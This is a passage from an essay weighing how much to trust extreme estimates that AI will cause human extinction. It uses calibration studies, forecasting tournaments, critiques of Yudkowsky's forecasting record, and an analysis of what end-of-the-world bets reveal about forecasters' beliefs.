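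In the next experiment, people gave odds instead of percentages, since they may not have been used to percentages. The questions were now about causes of death, for example whether leukaemia or drowning kills more Americans. Accuracy kept up with the stated odds until about 3 to 1, then almost stopped rising. When people said 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, which is odds of less than 3 to 1. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

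Stated odds of 1,000,000 to 1 are 10,000 times as high as odds of 100 to 1, but people's actual odds of being right were only about three times as high. If experts on AI are similar, it hardly matters whether Yampolskiy's figure is 99.9% or 99.999999%.

Fischhoff and colleagues then gave people a 20-minute lecture explaining odds, with a chart for converting odds into probabilities. This didn't help much. When people put the odds that their answer was right at 1,000 to 1, they were still right only about five times for every time they were wrong.

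The researchers also tested whether people believed their own numbers, by offering a bet on every answer to which a person had given odds of 50 to 1 or better. The person would pay $1 for each of these answers that was wrong. For each of these answers, right or wrong, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, and pay the person $1 if it was red. People would break even on average if one in 51 of these answers was wrong, and make money if fewer were. When the game was hypothetical, 39 of 42 people said they would play, and together they would have lost more than $140. When it was real, 13 of 19 agreed to play. About 12% of the answers they bet on were wrong, and all 13 lost, though the researchers didn't collect the money.

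The people who lost this game sincerely believed their estimates. An expert's willingness to stake his savings on a 99% estimate likewise shows that he believes it, but not that it is accurate.

One objection is that quiz writers like tricky questions. Many people confuse absinthe with amethyst, a precious stone, and a quiz full of such questions will make almost anyone look overconfident. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed a theory of when overconfidence should appear, disappear or reverse. When they asked questions drawn at random from a natural set, such as which of two German cities has more people, the overconfidence disappeared.

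The same textbook also reports that expert bridge players, bookmakers' oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. They all find out quickly and repeatedly whether they were right, but nobody who forecasts human extinction gets that kind of practice.

### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Political forecasts are more like forecasts about AI than quiz questions are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts for about twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*, he analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. David Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that 15% of the events these experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called a sure thing didn't. Neither years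 of experience nor access to classified information made a difference.

The "impossible" forecasts were right 85% of the time, while the "sure thing" forecasts were right about 73% of the time. One likely reason is that most things in politics stay roughly the same from one year to the next, so it's safer to predict that something won't happen. A forecast that AI will kill everyone is a forecast of an enormous change. But the same caution applies to optimists, since LeCun's p(doom) of below 0.01% belongs with the "nearly impossible" forecasts, and about one in seven of those events happened.

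Tetlock's figures apply to confident answers to questions that seemed worth asking, so they don't imply that anything an expert calls impossible has a 15% chance of happening. Researchers ask about things that might plausibly go either way, and nobody asked Tetlock's experts, for example, whether Belgium would invade Canada. Whether AI will cause human extinction is probably a question that could plausibly go either way, given how many informed people disagree about it. But an optimist who thinks extinction is about as likely as a Belgian invasion of Canada won't accept the comparison.

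Tetlock's experts had little training in probability and no reward for accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied forecasters who worked under better conditions. They were volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The 2,860 volunteers made nearly 500,000 forecasts over three years on questions such as who would be the next pope. They could update their forecasts at any time, and they saw their scores.

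The forecasters were very well calibrated overall. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. An hour of training beforehand roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone. But the most confident forecasts were much worse calibrated than the rest. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, and those made with absolute certainty came true only 84% of the time.

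Someone who moved from 95% to 100% was, on average, less likely to be right. Moore and colleagues found this drop in accuracy in every group, including people whose training had specifically warned them about overconfidence. It was worst when people were certain early, with most of a question's running time left.

An expert may say they have already allowed for the chance of being wrong. That was a good answer to the model-uncertainty formula but is a weaker one here, because the tournament's 84% is the success rate of people's final figures, after any allowance they had made for error.

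The tournament's organisers deliberately left out easy questions. They wanted events with a chance of between 10% and 90%, so anyone who was certain was disagreeing with them about the odds. If the tournament had also included questions with obvious answers, people who were certain would have been right much more often.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 participants directly estimated the risk of catastrophe. They were a mix of superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* that the participants should have been able to agree on good forecasts by combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, given enough discussion and prizes for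 accuracy and good arguments.

They didn't. The table gives their median estimates at the end. The first two rows cover the AI specialists, and the last row covers specialists from every field.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Humanity dies out from any cause | 6% | 1% |

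The two groups' odds of extinction from AI differed by about a factor of eight, and four months of discussion barely moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when no result will soon embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

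That pattern is a fair reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't prove it. Someone who thinks AI will be useful and harmless until it becomes powerful enough to take over should make ordinary forecasts about the near future and extreme ones about the distant future. The superforecasters weren't going to be proven wrong soon either.

The Forecasting Research Institute later ran another study with 22 people chosen for their disagreement about AI. The sceptical group gave a 0.12% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group gave 20%, which is still far below 95%.

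### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities the groups gave in 2022 to what later happened.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
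| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had been almost 98% sure that the Olympiad result wouldn't happen by then. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The evidence for the specialists' view of AI is therefore weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 you would get by multiplying the ratios between the two columns, which assumes the results were independent.

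The same forecasters overestimated green technology, so this result doesn't show that they underestimate technology in general, or that the superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore too low. On green technology, the specialists were further off than the superforecasters. The specialists expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

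Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute split the participants into four groups by the accuracy of their near-term forecasts. It found no significant relationship between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk of extinction from AI.

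The superforecasters' low estimates make a weak case for dismissing a 99% estimate, because their record is good in general but poor on AI. Still, underestimating how fast AI would improve is a different mistake from underestimating what a very capable AI would do to people. In the institute's 2026 poll, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity at only 10%, even assuming rapid progress. The AI specialists of 2022 had said 12% without that assumption. These were different people answering a slightly different question, but three years of surprisingly fast progress don't seem to have pushed the typical expert towards near-certainty.

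### What the record does to a new "99%"

Suppose an outsider collects a hundred claims that people said they were 99% sure of, and finds that 85 came true. Forecasts made with absolute certainty in the Good Judgment Project came true at about that rate. If an expert then tells her he is 99% sure of something else, and she knows nothing more about the claim or the expert, she should be about 85% sure of it. That lowers the odds that the claim is true from 99 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, and raises the chance that it is false from 1% to 15%.

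This is a real reason to think that 99% is too high, and it requires no knowledge of AI. But it only brings her down to 85%, which would still be a terrifying p(doom). These numbers don't justify a drop from 99% to somewhere near zero, though people who bring up overconfidence often talk as if it did.

To go lower than 85%, she has to know more about the claim, for example that other informed people reject it. Perhaps 80 of her hundred claims were uncontroversial and 76 of those came true, while the other 20 were disputed and only 9 of those did. The total is still 85, but she should give a disputed claim from this collection a 45% chance of being true. These figures are invented, but a real collection could have a similar split.

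How likely the claim was before the expert spoke also matters. In a quiz with two possible answers, a person who knows nothing has a 50% chance of being right. If people's near-certain answers are right 85% of the time, their near-certainty multiplies the odds of being right by about 5.7. An outsider who hears an expert say "99%" could multiply her own starting odds by the same amount.

| Her credence before hearing the expert | If "99%" multiplies the odds by 5.7 | If it multiplies them by 99 |
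|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 50% | 85% | 99% |

The middle column is probably too harsh on the expert when the starting probability is low. If a friend says she is 99% sure that her phone number ends in 4471, we believe her, although the chance of those four digits was one in 10,000 before she spoke. People usually need better evidence before they say "99%" about something that seemed unlikely. We can't use a table of success rates to determine how much better the evidence for AI catastrophe is than the evidence behind a typical overconfident forecast, because that depends on facts about AI.

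### Where the comparison may fail

Superintelligence would be new, whereas elections follow many earlier elections and quiz questions already have settled answers. Certainty about it could be even less reliable than in Tetlock's study, since nobody has had practice predicting it. But people who know physics could be confident about a meteor strike even if none had happened before, and the dispute about AI is partly over whether the pessimists have a theory as good as physics.

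Experts may also be better at long-range forecasts than Tetlock's early results suggest. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts in Tetlock's 2005 book did. They examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average error score of 0.034, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. Specialists did no better than other forecasters at predicting changes to national borders.

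Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less than the others. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger because it made their work look important. The result is weak evidence against the suspicion that people who study AI risk must be inflating it. But only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation specialists. The answer scale also went up in steps of 10%, and 65% of all the answers were zero, so the study can't show whether to believe specialists who say 1% or 99%.

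Some forecasts should arguably be made more extreme. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock describes several advisers who each tell a leader that something is 70% likely, but base this on different evidence, such as code-breaking or a separate source. The leader should be more than 70% confident, because each adviser lacks the others' evidence. If the advisers all started from 50% and their evidence is completely independent, two of them together justify about 84%, and five justify almost 99%. Forecasters call this adjustment extremising, and Tetlock says its size should depend on how diverse the advisers' viewpoints are.

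Extremising corrects averages, so it doesn't help a single expert who says 99%. It could still change how an outsider interprets the estimates of the many researchers who say 5%, and the direction of the change depends on what probability they started with. Suppose two of them reached 5% from independent evidence. If they started at 50%, both found strong evidence of safety, and their combined evidence justifies a p(doom) of about 0.3%. If they started at 1%, both found evidence of danger, and the combined figure is about 22%. With five researchers who each moved from 1% to 5% on independent evidence, it would be about 97%.

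Many moderate estimates could together support near-certainty only if each researcher had found separate evidence, but researchers have mostly been watching the same AI systems improve.

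## Whether an expert's past mistakes justify discounting the present forecast

Quizzes and tournaments show how far to trust very confident people in general. Yudkowsky has been making forecasts since the 1990s, so a layperson could also check how his own forecasts have turned out. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, did this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

Garfinkel was writing after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, which Kraus dates to April 1, 2022. In that post, Yudkowsky treated humanity's death as practically certain and gave few real arguments, but the post had a big effect on readers. Garfinkel took this as a sign that they were trusting it because Yudkowsky had written it.

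He claims only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than they would to any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He still recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, and he called even that extremely high.

Giving an expert more weight for having thought about AI risk the longest could change a layperson's estimate a lot. Suppose twenty people have studied the risk for years. Nineteen of them say 10%, and Yudkowsky, who has thought about it the longest, says 99%. If the layperson gives all twenty equal weight, her estimate is about 14%. If she gives Yudkowsky as much weight as the other nineteen together, it is about 55%.

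### The forecasts Garfinkel chose

In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first aimed to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived.

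Critics sometimes get this example wrong. Yudkowsky's 2010 date was for the arrival of nanotechnology, not for the disaster, but Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, wrote that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post, quotes a 1999 message in which Yudkowsky did date the disaster, expecting "nanowar" before 2015 and giving humanity at most a 30% chance "of making it".

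That forecast was badly wrong, but less extreme than a p(doom) of 99%. Even if we treat the 30% as his chance that humanity would survive to 2015, which he didn't quite say, someone who said 95% gave only about three times as much probability to what happened. If he had been 99% sure of doom, that person would have given it 95 times as much. Part of his view also remains untested. He was nearly certain that people would misuse nanotechnology if they had it, but it never arrived. He was wrong about the date, but Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, was giving a rough date of 2013 at the time.

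Garfinkel's next example is an estimate from 2000 by Yudkowsky's institute that its own AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute called this only a guess that depended on funding. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky greatly overrated his technical work from those years, although Garfinkel admits he had only skimmed some of it.

Yudkowsky's 2010 target date for building a self-improving AI was not another failed forecast, though a critic could present it as one. He set the target in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) and repeated it when he announced the plan on January 1, 2000. The plan says explicitly that 2010 wasn't the most likely date. He chose it because he thought the AI had to be built by then to arrive before nanotechnology.

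Yudkowsky later debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would become powerful. He described a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement" that has a few deep insights and builds an AI able to rewrite its own code. The AI soon becomes vastly more capable. Garfinkel places this remark in their 2008 debate, but it comes from their in-person debate in 2011, which they included in the book of their exchange.

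Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's reasons were far too weak for such an extreme forecast. Yudkowsky had pointed out, for example, that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte and that humans achieve far more than chimpanzees with a brain of much the same design. Hanson had accused him of underrating the importance of computing power and data, and progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of both. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

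The remaining examples are about arguments. In the early 2010s Yudkowsky's p(doom) was around 50%, and Garfinkel thinks the case for it had large gaps, especially its reliance on a very sudden takeoff. In 2016 Yudkowsky emphasised "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that anyone whose choices follow certain consistency rules acts as if maximising a single quantity, and use it to draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the theorem implies little about real AI systems, and Garfinkel agrees.

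| Yudkowsky's statement | What anyone can check | What takes expertise or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 | It didn't | How reasonable the guess was in 1999 |
| His institute's AI will surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't | How much "only a guess" excuses |
| A small team in a basement could set off a sudden takeoff | The leading AI companies are huge and spend vast sums on computing | Whether a sudden jump could still come |
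| The early arguments justify a p(doom) of about 50% | That he held this view | Whether the arguments were good enough |
| Coherence arguments support worrying about AI | That he used them | Whether they do |

A layperson can score the first two statements without help, but they are also the oldest. She would need expertise to judge the statements that reveal most about how Yudkowsky reasons now, and even experts find those difficult. Garfinkel later wrote that Shah and another reader had shown him a more favourable way to read Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments, and that he might drop that example from his post. Yudkowsky's forecasts are also harder to score because he avoids dates. He has said he fears that any probabilities he stated for when AI will arrive would be worse than his intuitions.

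### Whether a mistake at twenty still counts

One reader compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's old high-school essay. Yudkowsky asks visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He has pointed out that in 1999 almost nobody he knew attached probabilities to forecasts.

Garfinkel doesn't accept the comparison with the foolish essays teenagers often write. Very few teenagers conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, help found an organisation to prevent it, and spend years on the work. The old belief also closely resembles the present one. It would be strange to ignore it completely, although a person can change a lot in 27 years.

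Whether the expert learned from the mistake matters more. Someone who gives up a failed forecast and the habits behind it deserves more trust than someone who makes the same forecast again with a later date. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* gives the example of Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famines in the 1960s. In 1971 Ehrlich said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. In 2015, after decades of failed predictions, he said his language would now be even more apocalyptic. In an earlier review of futurists, Luu found that poor predictors tended not to examine their errors seriously, and promoted their next predictions with a few selected successes.

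Yudkowsky has written at length about his early errors. But according to Garfinkel, he mostly asks why he took so long to see that AI was dangerous, rather than why he had been so sure about nanotechnology. If that's right, he learned that he hadn't been worried enough about AI, which wouldn't correct a tendency to overestimate danger. Garfinkel hadn't read everything Yudkowsky wrote, and a layperson who hasn't either can't tell whether Garfinkel is right.

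### Deferring to a number or to a worldview

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected strongly to Garfinkel's post. He considers Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very hard topic, and wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. Most people have no such list of failures because they never made big claims, so laypeople who trust only those with clean records will end up trusting people who said very little.

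Ngo also thinks Garfinkel's method is unfair to people who state what their own model implies, without adjusting for other people's opinions. Hinton's two estimates show how large that adjustment can be. If everyone reports only the adjusted figure, people defer to others who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers lose their influence.

Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having probabilities that deserve unusual weight. He later wrote that the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. Being early can even be a bad sign, since some people are early because they become confident before the evidence justifies it. He still thinks people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, all else being equal.

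As better evidence, Ngo pointed out that the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is some evidence in Yudkowsky's favour if people changed their minds after examining his arguments. But Garfinkel complained that many of them were deferring to Yudkowsky, and to the extent that they were, their agreement adds no more evidence than that of the followers of Goldman's guru.

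Ngo and Shah agree that Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident. Ngo proposes correcting for this and then giving a lot of weight to the corrected version of Yudkowsky's worldview, meaning his whole connected picture of AI and what to do about it. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of something and should be 45% sure, Ngo thinks the difference would rarely change whether someone should fund a project, because other errors in a field as uncertain as AI safety are at least as large. He thinks it matters more whether a thinker has found the right things to worry about.

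Shah answered that people who have to make decisions today need the number. He calculated that a p(doom) of 99.99% cuts the value of work against pandemics by a factor of 10,000, while a p(doom) below 50% cuts it by less than a factor of two. A funder deciding whether to move money from pandemics to AI can't treat those two cases as roughly the same.

Ngo replied that Shah was taking one of Yudkowsky's beliefs without the others that go with it. Yudkowsky also seems to think that extra money for AI safety would achieve very little. A funder who accepts his p(doom) but not his pessimism about funding is acting on a combination of views that perhaps nobody holds. If both kinds of work look nearly hopeless, the factor of 10,000 alone doesn't show which deserves the money.

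He tried to show with an example that the exact amount of deference matters little. In the example, a project is valuable only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, which Yudkowsky thinks is 90% likely and Ngo thinks is 10% likely. If we halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% for overconfidence, then give it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure 70%, the combined probability is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. The project is then worth only about twice as much as it would be on Ngo's estimate alone.

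Shah thought this was a crazy way to compare projects. The choice between funding deworming and giving cash to poor families depends on how much good each would do, which can differ enormously, as well as on how likely deworming's supporters are to be right. Ngo then explained that he wanted people to divide their resources between worldviews and spend each share on whatever is most important according to that worldview. Shah agreed that this was reasonable, but pointed out that the size of each share still matters, because cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all the money.

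I think both are right about different decisions. Someone choosing what to read about AI risk can follow Ngo and read Yudkowsky without caring whether he should have said 99% or 50%. On whether 99% is too high, Ngo agrees with the critics. He gave Yudkowsky's worldview only 15% or 20% credence. But he and Shah are experts using their own knowledge of AI. Shah added that if he lacked that expertise and wanted to defer, he would be inclined to give significant weight to Yudkowsky's actual views, without correcting them first.

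A layperson could discount some of an expert's claims more than others. The reviewer in *Book review* (2025) recommends reading Yudkowsky and Soares with Arthur C. Clarke's first law in mind: a distinguished elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, but one who says something is impossible is very probably wrong. The reviewer takes their warnings seriously but thinks they dismiss some safety strategies too confidently. Clarke's law is only a rule of thumb, but it applies to extreme forecasts. "AI could kill everyone" is a claim about what's possible, while a p(doom) of 99% also implies that everything that might save us is almost sure to fail.

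### Extreme forecasts that came true

Sceptics of AI worries have a poor record too. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls being dismayed at a 2015 effective altruism conference, which he attended as a journalist, that people mostly wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article for Vox warning that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping the poor. He now says it's extremely obvious that he was wrong.

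Matthews had relied on two rules that many laypeople still use. He assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, and he distrusted any argument that took many leaps of imagination. But most computer scientists did not foresee how well the current methods would work. Matthews now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk, so he isn't neutral, although he is admitting his own mistake.

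The worried camp has had more precise successes. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, a figure many people thought wild. Matthews says the actual figure is on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI escapes human control, described the world of 2026 five years in advance. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

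None of these forecasts are Yudkowsky's, so he shouldn't get credit for them, and Kokotajlo shouldn't be blamed for the nanotechnology forecast. Yudkowsky's own later record is mixed. In 2025 someone reread part of a 2021 debate between him and Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance, and thought Christiano had done slightly better. Christiano had expected AI to earn more money and attract more investment before reaching human level than Yudkowsky had, and its coding ability to improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky had been closer on AI's striking success at the mathematics olympiad. The same person found the two hard to compare because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

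Matthews doesn't ask readers to adopt this community's estimates of the danger, which vary widely. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a reader who had once thought AI would come to nothing accepted that the worriers had been right about its progress, and even too cautious. The reader added that whether they had done much to change the risk was "a different debate". A good record on progress makes it harder to dismiss the worriers as fantasists, but it is compatible with a p(doom) of 5%.

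### How the choice of forecasts settles the verdict

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. Suppose 30 of a forecaster's 40 checkable forecasts came true. A critic could accurately list six failures, or an admirer six successes, but neither list would show that the forecaster was right three times out of four.

How much a list of failures should count depends on how easily someone could have made one for a better forecaster. Suppose a determined critic could find six such failures for every unreliable forecaster and for 90% of reliable ones. A layperson who thought Yudkowsky equally likely to be either should then move from 50% to only about 53% that he's unreliable. If the critic could find six for just 10% of reliable forecasters, she should move to about 91%. One of Garfinkel's readers thought anyone could write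 a similar post about almost any leading thinker, which would put the share of reliable forecasters with such a list nearer 90%.

In his reflections, Garfinkel explained that he had been reading old papers and mailing lists, and had come to think that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He meant to argue this by listing those beliefs, but realised that he had used the ones that came to mind first and couldn't show that they were the main ones. He therefore dropped the claim and labelled his list of examples cherry-picked. He also conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, though he still thinks the record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

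His original plan would have given better evidence, because a rule such as "count the belief he built his work on" selects forecasts regardless of how they turned out. The result would still be open to argument. The beliefs about nanotechnology and his own team's AI would count as failures, but his later belief that AI would become enormously powerful and hard to control has partly come true, and the prediction that everyone will die is the forecast in dispute.

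The same belief can look more or less mistaken depending on which statement of it a critic quotes. In the 1999 message, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humans. By October 2000, his institute was giving 2008 or 2010. Both forecasts were too early, but the second was off by about ten more years, so a critic who quotes it makes him look worse.

Even a complete record of an expert's forecasts can mislead if the scorer is generous. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%. People are also bad at scoring themselves. One participant in the discussion of the satirical post noticed that friends who pick stocks compare their results with the market only when their shares are up, and so believe they beat it, although they could easily check.

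Luu also examined the record of Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent AI sceptic. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% that year and again the next. In January 2026 he said that AI models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu notes that whether a person was right doesn't settle whether their reasoning was good, so he examined Zitron's reasoning as well and thought it was just as poor. A layperson who had been relying on Zitron for reassurance should stop, but neither his failures nor Yudkowsky's change how likely AI is to kill everyone.

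## What a bet on the end of the world can reveal

A bet has terms that both sides agree on in advance, whereas critics and admirers can each pick the old forecasts that suit them. A bet also makes exaggeration expensive. Suppose someone says she is 99% sure of something but privately thinks it 60% likely. Saying so costs her nothing, but if she stakes $99 to win $1, she should expect to lose $39. So people often challenge an expert with an alarming p(doom) to put money on it, and take a refusal as a sign that the expert doesn't believe the number.

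An ordinary bet can't reveal how likely someone thinks extinction is. Suppose Alice bets Bob $100 at even odds that AI will kill everyone by 2030. If she is right, she won't be alive to collect. If she is wrong, she owes him $100. She should therefore refuse the bet at any odds, even if she is certain that AI will kill everyone by then.

### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Garett Jones described a way round this in a 2012 Econlib post. The optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date. Jones called it an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium up front and pays out only if nothing goes wrong. He suggested that for $1 today, a pessimist might promise $2 in twelve years if she can put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if she can't.

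Bryan Caplan, another economist, made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and they favour Caplan. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would owe the $200 even if an AI had permanently taken control of the world but left some people alive there. Caplan also technically wins if a person deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world. He said he would have given the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

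In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year, made a much larger bet with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

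Colbourn then accepted Caplan's old terms as well. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 1, 2030. Caplan says only Yudkowsky had been willing to make this bet with him before.

| Bet | Paid now | Repaid if people survive | Length | Real interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
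| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3 years 8 months | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | at least 19% |

The last column gives the yearly rate, above inflation, at which the first sum would grow into the second. All three bets double the optimist's money, so the rates differ only because the later bets are much shorter.

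### The credence each bet requires

Suppose a pessimist has no other way to borrow. She gets $1 now and repays k dollars at the deadline if the world survives. Her credence that it won't survive is p. Her discount factor, d, is what a dollar at the deadline is worth to her today, supposing she lives to spend it. In today's terms, she expects the repayment to cost her k·d·(1 − p), so she gains from the bet if

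1 > k·d·(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p > 1 − 1/(k·d)

In the 2017 bet, k is 2. If Yudkowsky discounts the future at 3% a year, a dollar thirteen years away is worth about 68 cents to him, so k·d is 1.36 and he gains if his p is above about 27%. In the 2024 bet, if Colbourn discounts the future at 5% a year, d is about 0.84 and he gains if his p is above about 40%.

These thresholds depend heavily on the discount rate, especially for the longer bet.

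| Discount rate per year | p needed for the 2017 bet | p needed for the 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | none | 29% |

If Yudkowsky discounts future money at 5.5% a year or more, he should take Caplan's $100 even if he is sure that everyone will be fine. An observer who doesn't know his discount rate therefore can't tell from the bet whether he puts the probability of catastrophe at 27% or at zero.

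The formula also works for the optimist. Grilo assumed that he could otherwise earn 5% a year above inflation on shares, which would turn his €10,000 into about €12,000 by the deadline. He therefore needed a 60% chance of receiving the €20,000, which leaves a 40% chance of not receiving it, the same figure as Colbourn's threshold. Taking the bet shows that he thought repayment more likely than not, but it comes nowhere near showing that he put the risk of extinction at one in ten million. In his own calculation, he expected to get only 90% of the repayment on average. The missing 10% is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the risk of extinction he believed in, so practically all of it must be the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

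None of these bets can show that anyone is nearly certain of doom, because k is too low. A person who was 99% sure that everyone would die by the end of 2027 could have promised about €1.2 million in return for Grilo's €10,000 and still expected to gain. At 95%, she could have promised about €240,000. Colbourn promised €20,000, which fits his estimate, in the discussion of the bet, that humanity had about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years.

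The p in the formula also differs somewhat from a p(doom), because it counts extinction only if it happens before the deadline. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone this century, but gives it only a 20% chance of happening by 2030, should turn down the 2017 bet if she discounts at 3%. The p also includes every future in which repaying would be no sacrifice, even the good ones. If AI makes everyone extremely rich by 2030, the $200 won't matter to Yudkowsky. So a person who expected either extinction or paradise by then, and thought paradise far more likely, would find the bet attractive too.

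### If the pessimist can get a loan

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on the 2017 bet whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He wouldn't, and this is a serious problem for the calculation above, which assumed that the pessimist couldn't borrow.

Suppose she can borrow $1 from a bank at a real interest rate of i for T years. If the world survives, she repays (1 + i)^T dollars. If it ends, she repays nothing, just as with the bet. The expected costs in today's terms are

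- loan: (1 + i)^T · d · (1 − p)
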